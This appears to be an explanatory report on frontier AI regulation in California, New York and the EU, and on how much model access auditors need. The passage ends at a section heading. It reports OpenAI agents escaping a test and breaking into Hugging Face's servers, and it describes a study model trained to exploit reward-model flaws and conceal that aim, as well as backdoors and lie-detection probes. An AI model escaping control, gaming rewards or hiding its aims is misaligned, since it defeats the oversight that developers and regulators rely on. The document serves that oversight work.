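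In October 2023 US President Biden ordered companies to tell the Commerce Department if they planned to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations or acquired a very large computing cluster. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. If an AI chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would reach that threshold in roughly a month.

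A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must:

- publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report when they release a new model, with summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved
- send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose
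- report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but their release reports need only basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. This definition fits some systemic risks badly. If one fault in a widely used model cost 1,000 banks $2 million each on different days, lawyers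 could argue over whether that was one incident or 1,000. The Act also excludes falls in the value of shares, so most losses in a stock-market crash would not count towards the $1 billion.

Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The Act does not give the Office of Emergency Services the power to demand that text, although the attorney general could presumably seek it in an investigation.

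A developer must give the emergency office a confidential summary of "any assessment" of internal risk, so the summary's value depends on how seriously the developer assessed that risk. The office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The Act expressly lets officials pass incident reports to other state agencies and the federal government, but the same clause does not mention the summaries. A bank supervisor might therefore never learn of a risk that the office had on file.

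Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. A well-funded laboratory with no product to sell could train a frontier model and fail to report an incident without facing this penalty. No penalty under the law appears to have become public by December 2026.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes the approach as trusting companies to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what they say. Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Kwon and Casper (2026) are more doubtful about the verification. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, they point out that California receives summaries of internal risk without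 the underlying test data, and they find no independent mechanism in the law for checking the summaries.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of California's definitions and reporting duties but makes some significant changes.

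New York requires a form of registration from large AI developers. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement names the company, its offices, its main owners and three people officials can contact. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes, and the office will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

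New York also gives developers less time than California does to report an incident. They have 72 hours from concluding that one has happened, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. A company therefore cannot gain time by delaying its conclusion. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

New York's office has more freedom to share the information it receives and to require more. It may pass on summaries of internal risk as well as incident reports, and may write rules that require further information. Both states can let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California's law lets the state accept a federal rule under which it receives no reports.

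Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that fails to file its disclosure statement faces a separate penalty of $1,000 a day. Over a year that comes to $365,000, which is less than a thousandth of the revenue of the smallest company the duty covers.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act uses the term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, whether or not a failure spreads from one firm to others.

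The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the notice may be due before training ends. Developers of these models must also assess and reduce their risks, keep technical documentation for the authorities, report serious incidents and publish a summary of the training data.

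A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission approved in 2025, explains how developers can comply. A developer that signs its safety chapter normally sends the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report describes the model, its risks, the tests and safeguards, and the developer's reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. The developer must update the report if the model changes enough to undermine those reasons. The public may see only a summary.

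The Code's deadline for first reporting an incident depends on the harm. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Developers outside the Code must still comply with the Act, but have to demonstrate their compliance in another way.

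Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If those are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require access to the model and its source code for the evaluation. Article 78 requires it to protect any trade secrets it receives.

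| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Training threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Must developers identify themselves? | No | Yes, if large | Yes, within two weeks |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
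| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with €20 billion of turnover, the largest EU fine would be €600 million. A company of that size might accept a $1 million fine in California rather than reveal something that would drive away a major customer. The EU penalty would be much harder to treat as a business expense, though the Commission has had little time to show whether it will impose one.

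### The Hugging Face incident

SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. The state said the incident did not meet its reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That conclusion is understandable, because three of the Act's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm that the Act calls catastrophic, and nobody had reported such harm.

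SB 53's fourth category of reportable incident covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour in a test designed to produce such deception. It was at least debatable whether the category applied to agents in a hacking test. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said that Governor Newsom should have accepted Wiener's stricter earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the incident.

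By contrast, Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the EU's AI Act, but warns that future incidents may not be.

Even a broader definition would not have given regulators a warning in time. Branch (2026) writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that the agents went undetected for days. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company identified its agents as the likely cause on 20 July. If all the rules had been in force and had covered the incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 23 July in New York, 25 July under the EU Code and 4 August in California. Shorter deadlines would help other companies check for the same weakness, but they cannot make a developer notice an attack sooner.

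### A model that never leaves the company

A company could train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and use it only internally, to write code and run experiments. Kwon and Casper explain why such a model may be riskier than a public one. Developers often remove safeguards for their own researchers, and an internal model may be able to change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Customers and outside researchers also cannot report its faults, because they do not use it.

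A regulator that wants to examine the model faces a circular problem:

1. It may demand information only from companies and models that the law covers.
2. Whether the law covers this model depends on facts such as its training compute and how the company uses it.
3. The company holds those facts, and the regulator cannot demand them until it has shown that the law applies.

A federal bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers of advanced AI to give the Energy Department code, training data and model weights on request. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them can run the model. But Kwon and Casper note that officials could not send a request to a company they did not know was covered. The bill's main sanction, blocking a model's release, would not deter a company that never planned to release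 it.

California's law applies to the hypothetical model, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training it. If the company is large, it must publish a framework that covers internal use and submit the confidential summaries. It does not have to publish a release report, because the law defines deployment as making the model available to someone outside the company. California has no register, so officials would have to find out for themselves that the company had crossed the threshold.

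In New York, a large company would have to file a disclosure statement if it developed or ran a model even partly in the state. Officials would know that the company existed and whom to call, but the statement would not have to list the company's internal models.

The EU's position is less certain. The Act's main duties apply when a company places a model on the market. A recital, an explanatory passage that guides how courts read the Act, says that a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal models in operational use. The same recital exempts some purely internal uses, but says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. It also excludes models used only for research before release. A company could therefore cite the recital to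 argue that an internal model is exempt, and the Commission could cite it to argue that the model is covered.

Officials may need a company's disclosures to learn that a disclosure law covers it, but this problem has limits. The law binds the company whether or not officials know that it applies, and any employee could expose a company that concealed a covered model. Officials also know the names of most companies rich enough to train one. They can see large data centres and could ask chip sellers and cloud providers who bought the computing power, as Biden's order began to do. But a data centre that trains one huge model looks much like one that trains ten smaller models or serves customers, so officials can use registration and outside evidence to identify a company more easily than a covered model.

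Risk assessments can also go out of date. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day through February. By March it may be able to do much more, even though the company judged each change too small to report. Both states require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word.

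Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does, such as whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure. That would match the risk well, but officials would have to rely on the company's own account. Alternatively, the duties could begin once a model had used a fixed amount of computing power in operation. Officials could check that more easily, though the threshold might capture harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

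### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators, each a fact that a company either discloses or does not. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though part of the fall may come from the addition of new indicators and companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Developers were especially secretive about training data and training compute, and a regulator needs to know the compute to tell whether these laws apply.

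The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates companies on their safety practices as well as their openness. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, test results and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas covering 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

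| Company | Overall grade | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | D- |

Every company scored at least as well on information sharing as it did overall, so disclosure seems to be among the easier parts of safety to get right, or at least to display. Mistral came last even though it is based in the EU, where disclosure law is strictest. However, the institute stopped collecting evidence before the European Commission could enforce that law.

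The grades involve a good deal of judgement because each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential. The information-sharing grade depends partly on politics, since it reflects whether companies support safety regulation and whether they endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence.

A company's disclosure score does not measure how safe its models are, since the company can honestly describe a dangerous model or say little about a safe one. OpenAI scored highest in the index's risk-assessment area, partly because it ran a broad range of tests and worked with outside testers. About five weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents escaped from one of the company's own tests and attacked Hugging Face. The grade may have fairly described how widely OpenAI tested its models, but it did not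 show whether the tests were safe to run.

### Employees who report risks

An employee can tell a regulator about an internal model that outsiders don't know exists. For years AI companies could discourage this by contract. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had not taken anyone's shares and would drop the terms.

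The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and to protect people who went public after other channels had failed. The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many AI risks do not involve any.

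SB 53 partly answers this complaint. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent such a report. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but does not have to allege a crime. If the employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on their response to each report.

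SB 53's new whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside the safety team who reports a breach of SB 53 can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, but the new protection does not apply if the engineer reports a grave danger that breaks no law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments to the bill for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. SB 53 also does not protect employees who go to the press, a protection proposed in the 2024 letter.

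New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. In the EU, general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. However, it applies only to breaches of the law, so it does not fully address the complaint in the 2024 letter.

Legal protection may also do little if a company's culture discourages employees from using it. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but said the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. An employee of one developer is also unlikely to know whether a rival's model has the same flaw, so a regulator would still have to compare reports from several companies.

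### Cost, leaks and boilerplate

Developers object that reporting is expensive, particularly when several governments require slightly different documents. New York will also charge large developers to fund its office. The two American states reduce the burden by using almost the same definitions, letting companies put the required facts in the model cards they already publish, and reserving the heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. If compliance cost such a company $5 million a year, that would be less than 1% of its revenue. The expense is a better reason to adopt a common form than to stop requiring reports.

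Leaks are a more serious worry. Kwon and Casper accept that developers have legitimate trade secrets and that competitors could obtain reports through a security breach or a public records request. Both states exempt incident reports and internal-risk summaries from public records requests, but these exemptions don't protect against breaches. Officials can reduce the damage a breach could do by collecting less, since they don't need to hold a model's weights to learn what it can do and who may use it. Kwon and Casper add that banking, nuclear and drug regulators already handle comparable secrets, though they needed secure facilities and expert staff.

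The last objection is that companies will fill their reports with boilerplate. A developer that must follow its own framework has a reason to write it vaguely, because a promise of "appropriate" safeguards is hard to violate. The index's reviewers found that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to stop a release. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but officials can still learn very little from a true statement.

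Published frameworks at least let outsiders see when a company lowers its standards. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

Regulators could also ask for less general description and more specific facts. New York requires developers to describe their methods "in detail", which goes slightly further than California's wording, and New York's office can write stricter rules. It could ask every developer how much compute its largest internal model used, which systems that model can change without human approval, and what outside software it depends on. Officials could compare the answers across companies and would notice if several named the same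 component.

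## How much access an examiner of an AI system needs

The disclosure laws in California, New York and the EU rely heavily on developers' own accounts of their models. Outside examiners need access to a model to check these accounts, but developers and examiners disagree about how much. If a model's answers reveal a danger well enough, examiners can test those instead of inspecting its secret internals, much as road tests substituted for reading Volkswagen's engine software. Otherwise, tests could miss a danger that appears only in certain conditions, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, which flew normally until a sensor failed.

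### What an examiner can do at each level

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It passes the text so far through dozens of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. It uses the last layer's activations to calculate a score, or logit, for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token.

With **black-box** access, an examiner sends prompts and reads the replies. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also counts some more generous arrangements as black-box. The examiner still works only with text, but might get a version of the model that has not learned to refuse harmful requests, read the reasoning the model writes before answering, or switch off the filters that screen its prompts and replies.

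**Grey-box** access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Suppose a model asked to help with an attack answers "yes" once in 10,000 times. An examiner who sees only replies would have to ask about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a single "yes", while one who sees the probabilities can read the figure from one reply. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on the examiner's own examples. If a little fine-tuning makes the model explain how to build a weapon, the knowledge was already in the model, which was only refusing to share it.

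**White-box** access lets an examiner read and change everything inside the model. It includes the gradients, which show how a small change in any internal number would alter the output. The examiner can use gradients to search for inputs that cause a failure instead of guessing. The examiner can also suppress the activations associated with refusal and see how the output changes.

Charnock and colleagues count token probabilities as grey-box access, while others count them as black-box, so an agreement between a developer and an examiner should list the signals it covers.

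### Training data, documents, logs, staff and time

Some facts about a model cannot be learned by examining the model alone. Its training data can show whether it was trained on dangerous subjects. By comparing several developers' data, an examiner could also discover that they all used the same corrupted source, which no test of a single model would reveal.

Documents help an examiner interpret test results. For example, a model that fails to answer a question about pathogens may not know the answer, or may be obeying an instruction that the developer adds to every conversation. Developers can provide some useful information even when they share very little. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR could not verify this from the statement alone.

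Logs record what a model did in use, and an examiner needs them to reconstruct an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face. Staff can tell the examiner about doubts missing from the documents, such as Boeing engineers' concerns about MCAS.

Examiners need time to use this access. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they usually cannot design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

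### The Access Levels proposed for the EU Code

The Code requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. It mentions three standards that could count as appropriate, and in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed an Access Level (AL) for each. Every level includes the access provided by the previous one.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
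| Standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |
| Model | Black-box, including unrestricted versions, written reasoning and control of the filters | Token probabilities, fine-tuning, control over how the model picks tokens, and the filters' responses | All activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with any training goal, and the filters themselves |
| Training data | Topics included and excluded | Same as AL1 | Detailed contents, and how the developer selected them |
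| Other information | Standing instructions, a list of safeguards and their performance, and statements about internal tests | Detailed test methods and settings | Full internal test reports, filter thresholds and rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates or low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

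The levels largely describe the access developers had already given, as far as the public record showed. Charnock and colleagues had found no outside evaluator with white-box access to a closed model, and none with more than 20 working days. They thought developers could clearly provide AL2 already. But past practice is weak evidence of what an examiner needs, because developers decided how much access to give.

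Choosing an access level based on the model's risk also assumes part of what the examination is meant to determine. A developer that believes its model is low-risk would offer AL1, the level least likely to prove it wrong. A safer rule would let the examiner move up an access level whenever the first results were ambiguous.

### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that an examiner needs more than black-box access to conduct a rigorous audit. Their case runs roughly as follows:

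1. A rigorous audit should find serious faults even if they appear only in unusual conditions, and should help to explain them.
2. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, and the examiner's own guesses determine which ones get tried.
3. Some faults appear on almost none of those inputs. A backdoor, for example, might do nothing until someone types a secret phrase.
4. Replies do not show what caused them, and an explanation that an examiner infers from replies alone may name the wrong cause.
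5. With access to the internals, an examiner can search for faults and test explanations in ways that queries do not allow.

Therefore black-box access is insufficient.

Black-box tests cannot rule out a hidden fault, because some faults are so rare that testing is unlikely to reveal them. If a fault appears only when a user enters a secret ten-word phrase, and each word comes from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible phrases. But many faults are not rare. After about 300 conversations, an examiner has a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one conversation in 100. The existence of rare faults therefore doesn't establish how many faults black-box tests would find.

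Whether internal access helps examiners needs to be tested by experiment. It helps only if they have methods for deriving a correct finding from millions of activations.

### The auditing game

In 2025 Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this with a model whose secret they already knew. Developers often train a language model with the help of a reward model, a second program that scores its replies. The researchers trained a version of Claude on invented documents that claimed reward models had certain flaws, such as giving recipes higher scores if they included chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. It began to exploit others described in the documents, so it had apparently acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, whatever users wanted. The researchers also trained it not to admit this aim.

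Four teams had three days to find a model's aim, which they did not know beforehand. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not.

This result is suggestive, but there were only four teams. If access had made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with queries only. It is also unclear how much the weights helped and how much the training data did, because the successful teams had both. The data contained documents describing the flaws, which anyone could find by searching. If a model picked up a bad aim by accident, its training data might contain no such documents.

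### Access, queries and computing power together

The auditing game compared two bundles of access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied three of the examiner's resources at once: depth of access to the model, number of queries, and computing power. For every combination they trained a probe, a small neural network that takes in what the examiner could see and outputs the audit's judgement. They tested the probe on cases outside its training data, and ran each combination 64 times to separate real differences from chance.

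| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are a model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's real response, or its response to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models examined | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | From 100 to 3,000 for each language model |
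| Size of probe, in adjustable numbers | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

A classifier here is a program that answers yes or no, like one a bank might use to approve loans. The classifiers in the experiment had five inputs and three hidden layers. The language models had between 24 billion and 72 billion weights.

The results can be plotted on a chart with queries along one axis and access along the other. Each level curve joins combinations that give equally good audits, much as a contour line on a map joins places of the same height. Where the curve slopes, an examiner can make up for less access with more queries, or for fewer queries with more access. Where it runs parallel to the queries axis, extra queries do not improve the audit.

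In the lie detection task, probes given both the text of replies and a summary of the token probabilities did nearly as well as probes given only the text, with less than a third as many transcripts. Averaged over the four language models, the text-only probes scored 0.850 with 1,800 transcripts, each consisting of a query and a reply, while the probes that also had the summary scored 0.847 with 560. The score is the chance that a probe rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

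### Fairness estimates

For fairness, queries and computing power mattered most. With all but the smallest probes, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, where the gap between the groups can range from 0 to 1. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Seeing further into the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Goyal and colleagues explain that a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an examiner can estimate it from the outputs alone. If about half of each group gets a yes and the examiner splits n queries equally between the groups, the typical error in the estimated gap is about 1/√n, which is 0.5 with 4 queries, 0.1 with 100 and 0.01 with 10,000. An examiner who can make 10,000 queries has little reason to ask for the model's internals to measure this gap.

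### Manipulated answers

In the second task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. To make the deception hard to spot, the researchers chose an input close to the real one for which the classifier gave the opposite answer with similar confidence.

Probes given only the model's yes-or-no answer scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Access to the logit raised the average score by 0.08, and access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retains input details that later layers have lost. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had access to more than the final answer.

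The amount of access the examiner needed depended on how careful the deception was. When the researchers simply substituted the nearest input that had the opposite answer, the classifier's logits for those inputs tended to be close to zero, indicating low confidence. A probe with access to the logit could then detect the deception almost perfectly.

The experiment made the examiner's task easier by pairing the false answers with the classifier's genuine activations for the substitute input. A developer willing to falsify an answer might also falsify the activations, which Goyal and colleagues did not test. They expect faking many layers consistently to be harder than flipping one answer. An examiner who runs the model personally would not have to rely on that expectation.

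### Lies

In the third task, users asked a language model simple true-or-false questions, such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city. The model had hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

The probe's score improved most, by 0.13 on average, when it could see its first hidden layer, the one nearest the output. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Goyal and colleagues also found that logistic regression, a much simpler method with no hidden layers, did about as well as the best probes.

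The averages hide large differences between the models. These are average scores for the largest probes:

| Model | Text only, 3,000 transcripts | Text and probabilities, 3,000 | Text, probabilities and one hidden layer, 100 | Text, probabilities and one hidden layer, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
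| Qwen | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

On Mistral and Gemma, an examiner with 3,000 transcripts and the probabilities did at least as well as one with 100 transcripts and a hidden layer. On Qwen, 30 times as many transcripts did not come close to making up for the missing layer. A regulator that based its access rule on tests of Gemma would therefore give an examiner of Qwen far too little access. More transcripts might have closed the gap, but the experiment had only about 450 statements per model, and its largest samples mostly repeated them.

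The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With all the access and data available, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new settings, the model answered a multiple-choice question differently when a user announced a harmful purpose than it did under neutral conditions. Probes trained on 3,000 transcripts did no better than guessing in this setting, scoring 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral.

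More transcripts also made the probes with hidden layers slightly worse at detecting new lies on average, and more access had the same effect in some settings. A plausible reason is that the probes had learned to recognise a model following an instruction to deceive, which is not quite the same as recognising a lie. This weakens the case for internal access more than the average scores suggest, because an examiner usually cannot know in advance what kind of lie to look for.

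### When more queries can replace a view of the internals

Developers and examiners can use these results to negotiate access. If a developer refuses to reveal its model's internals, an examiner who wants to estimate a fairness gap can ask for more queries instead and lose very little. Extra queries would be a poor substitute for the internals when detecting lies in Qwen, and a worthless one when detecting manipulated answers.

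A fairness estimate based on queries is reliable only if the answers are genuine. If the developer substitutes false answers, even 10,000 queries will give a precise but wrong estimate. Similarly, the EPA accurately measured emissions from Volkswagen's cars in the laboratory, but the cars polluted more on the road. An examiner who accepts query access instead of access to the model's internals therefore needs some other assurance that the answers come from the model people will use, such as running it on a machine the developer does not control.

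Charnock and colleagues disagree with Goyal and colleagues less than it first seems. They say that different aspects of access do not appear to be substitutable, but they have in mind faults such as backdoors, which an examiner is unlikely to find through queries even with the full training data. They accept that token probabilities can partly compensate for a short evaluation, because the examiner needs fewer samples. Goyal and colleagues measured an average, and extra queries estimate averages well. Neither paper gives a reason to expect that queries can replace access to the system's internals when the fault is rare.

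Together, the two papers suggest a compromise for lie detection, in which a developer grants AL2 access plus one hidden layer near the output, without the rest of AL3. AL2 alone includes token probabilities but no hidden layers, so it leaves out the access that helped most in the experiment. The developer might not even have to hand over the whole layer, since the probes in the main experiment received only 256 numbers from each layer for each reply, condensed from between 5,120 and 8,192. The extraction would also require little computation. Extracting the internal signals from all four models for the main test took 2.4 hours of processor time on high-end AI chips.

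This evidence is a limited basis for rules. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers and artificial data, and the third used standard test transcripts, with a separate probe for each language model. Better methods might achieve more with the same access, so the scores are minimums. The researchers did not let examiners choose each query based on the previous answer, and they did not test the value of training data, gradients or fine-tuning. They also needed full access to every model to draw the curves, which an examiner who is still negotiating does not have. A regulator would have to measure the exchange rate on open models and assume that it held for a closed one, which is risky given the gap between Gemma and Qwen.

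The experiments also examined one model at a time. A regulator would need comparable access to several developers' models to learn whether they share a flaw. For that purpose, limited access that every developer accepts could be more useful than white-box access to one model.

### Security and secrecy objections

Developers fear that examiners will leak or misuse what they see. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without safeguards. Smaller disclosures can also reveal secrets, since researchers have worked out details of a closed model's design from its token probabilities. An examiner who works for several developers may carry ideas from one to another without meaning to. Charnock and colleagues add that supervising an evaluation takes staff time and may delay a release.

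The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, set up a taskforce to examine these risks. Its report, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, draws on the views of 39 experts, including some from AI developers, and Google supported the project. It rates the danger of each kind of access as low, medium or high for several kinds of harm:

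- Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous. It rates high for tampering with the model, for removing its safeguards, for harmful use, and for intruders who keep their access afterwards.
- Permission to read the internals rates high for theft and for accidental exposure.
- Queries are among the least dangerous, but rate high for finding ways around the safeguards and medium for theft, because a rival can train an imitation on a model's answers.

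A developer that offers more queries instead of internal access still takes some risk, although a few thousand queries would probably be too few to copy a frontier model.

The ratings are the experts' judgements, and the report calls some of the threats hypothetical. Most of its real examples do not involve safety evaluators. The closest is Meta's LLaMA model. Meta sent it to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and it soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. The leak shows what can happen when a developer gives out copies of a model, but it is weaker evidence about the risk from an examiner who never receives a copy.

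Hurel and colleagues recommend controls that would give examiners more access while limiting what they can take away. Examiners would work in secure environments that block data exports, or on sealed hardware that protects the model's weights during use. Developers would grant tiers of access according to an examiner's clearance or task, log each session, and issue credentials that expire automatically. Examiners would undergo vetting, agree to destroy data afterwards, and report dangerous discoveries to the developer within a fixed time. Charnock and colleagues also suggest reading rooms on the developer's premises, and remote tools that let an examiner run some grey- and white-box tests while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

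These measures protect well against theft of the weights, because an examiner who cannot copy the weights cannot leak them. They offer less protection for ideas that an examiner remembers. For those, developers would have to rely on confidentiality agreements and perhaps on rules against working for a competitor soon after the examination.

The controls could also weaken the examination. Need-to-know rules require examiners to say in advance what they need, which is difficult with an unfamiliar technology. If the developer reviews an examiner's queries to check for copying, it also learns what the examiner is testing. It could then tailor the system to pass those tests, as Volkswagen did with its cars and emissions tests. The taskforce assigns every technical control to the developer alone. An independent operator could instead keep the logs and show them to the developer only if there were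 signs of theft.

Hurel and colleagues considered private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators. A regulator may be able to demand access that a private examiner has to negotiate, and its officials may face prison for leaking trade secrets. But a regulator would hold sensitive details about many developers' models, so it would need the same secure facilities at least as much as a private examiner does.

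## Who audits AI developers, and on what terms

An examiner with deep access to a model may still tell a regulator little if the developer decides what the examiner asks and which answers others may read. Outside researchers worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic several times in 2026, negotiating the terms with each company case by case.

### Audits, evaluations and inspections

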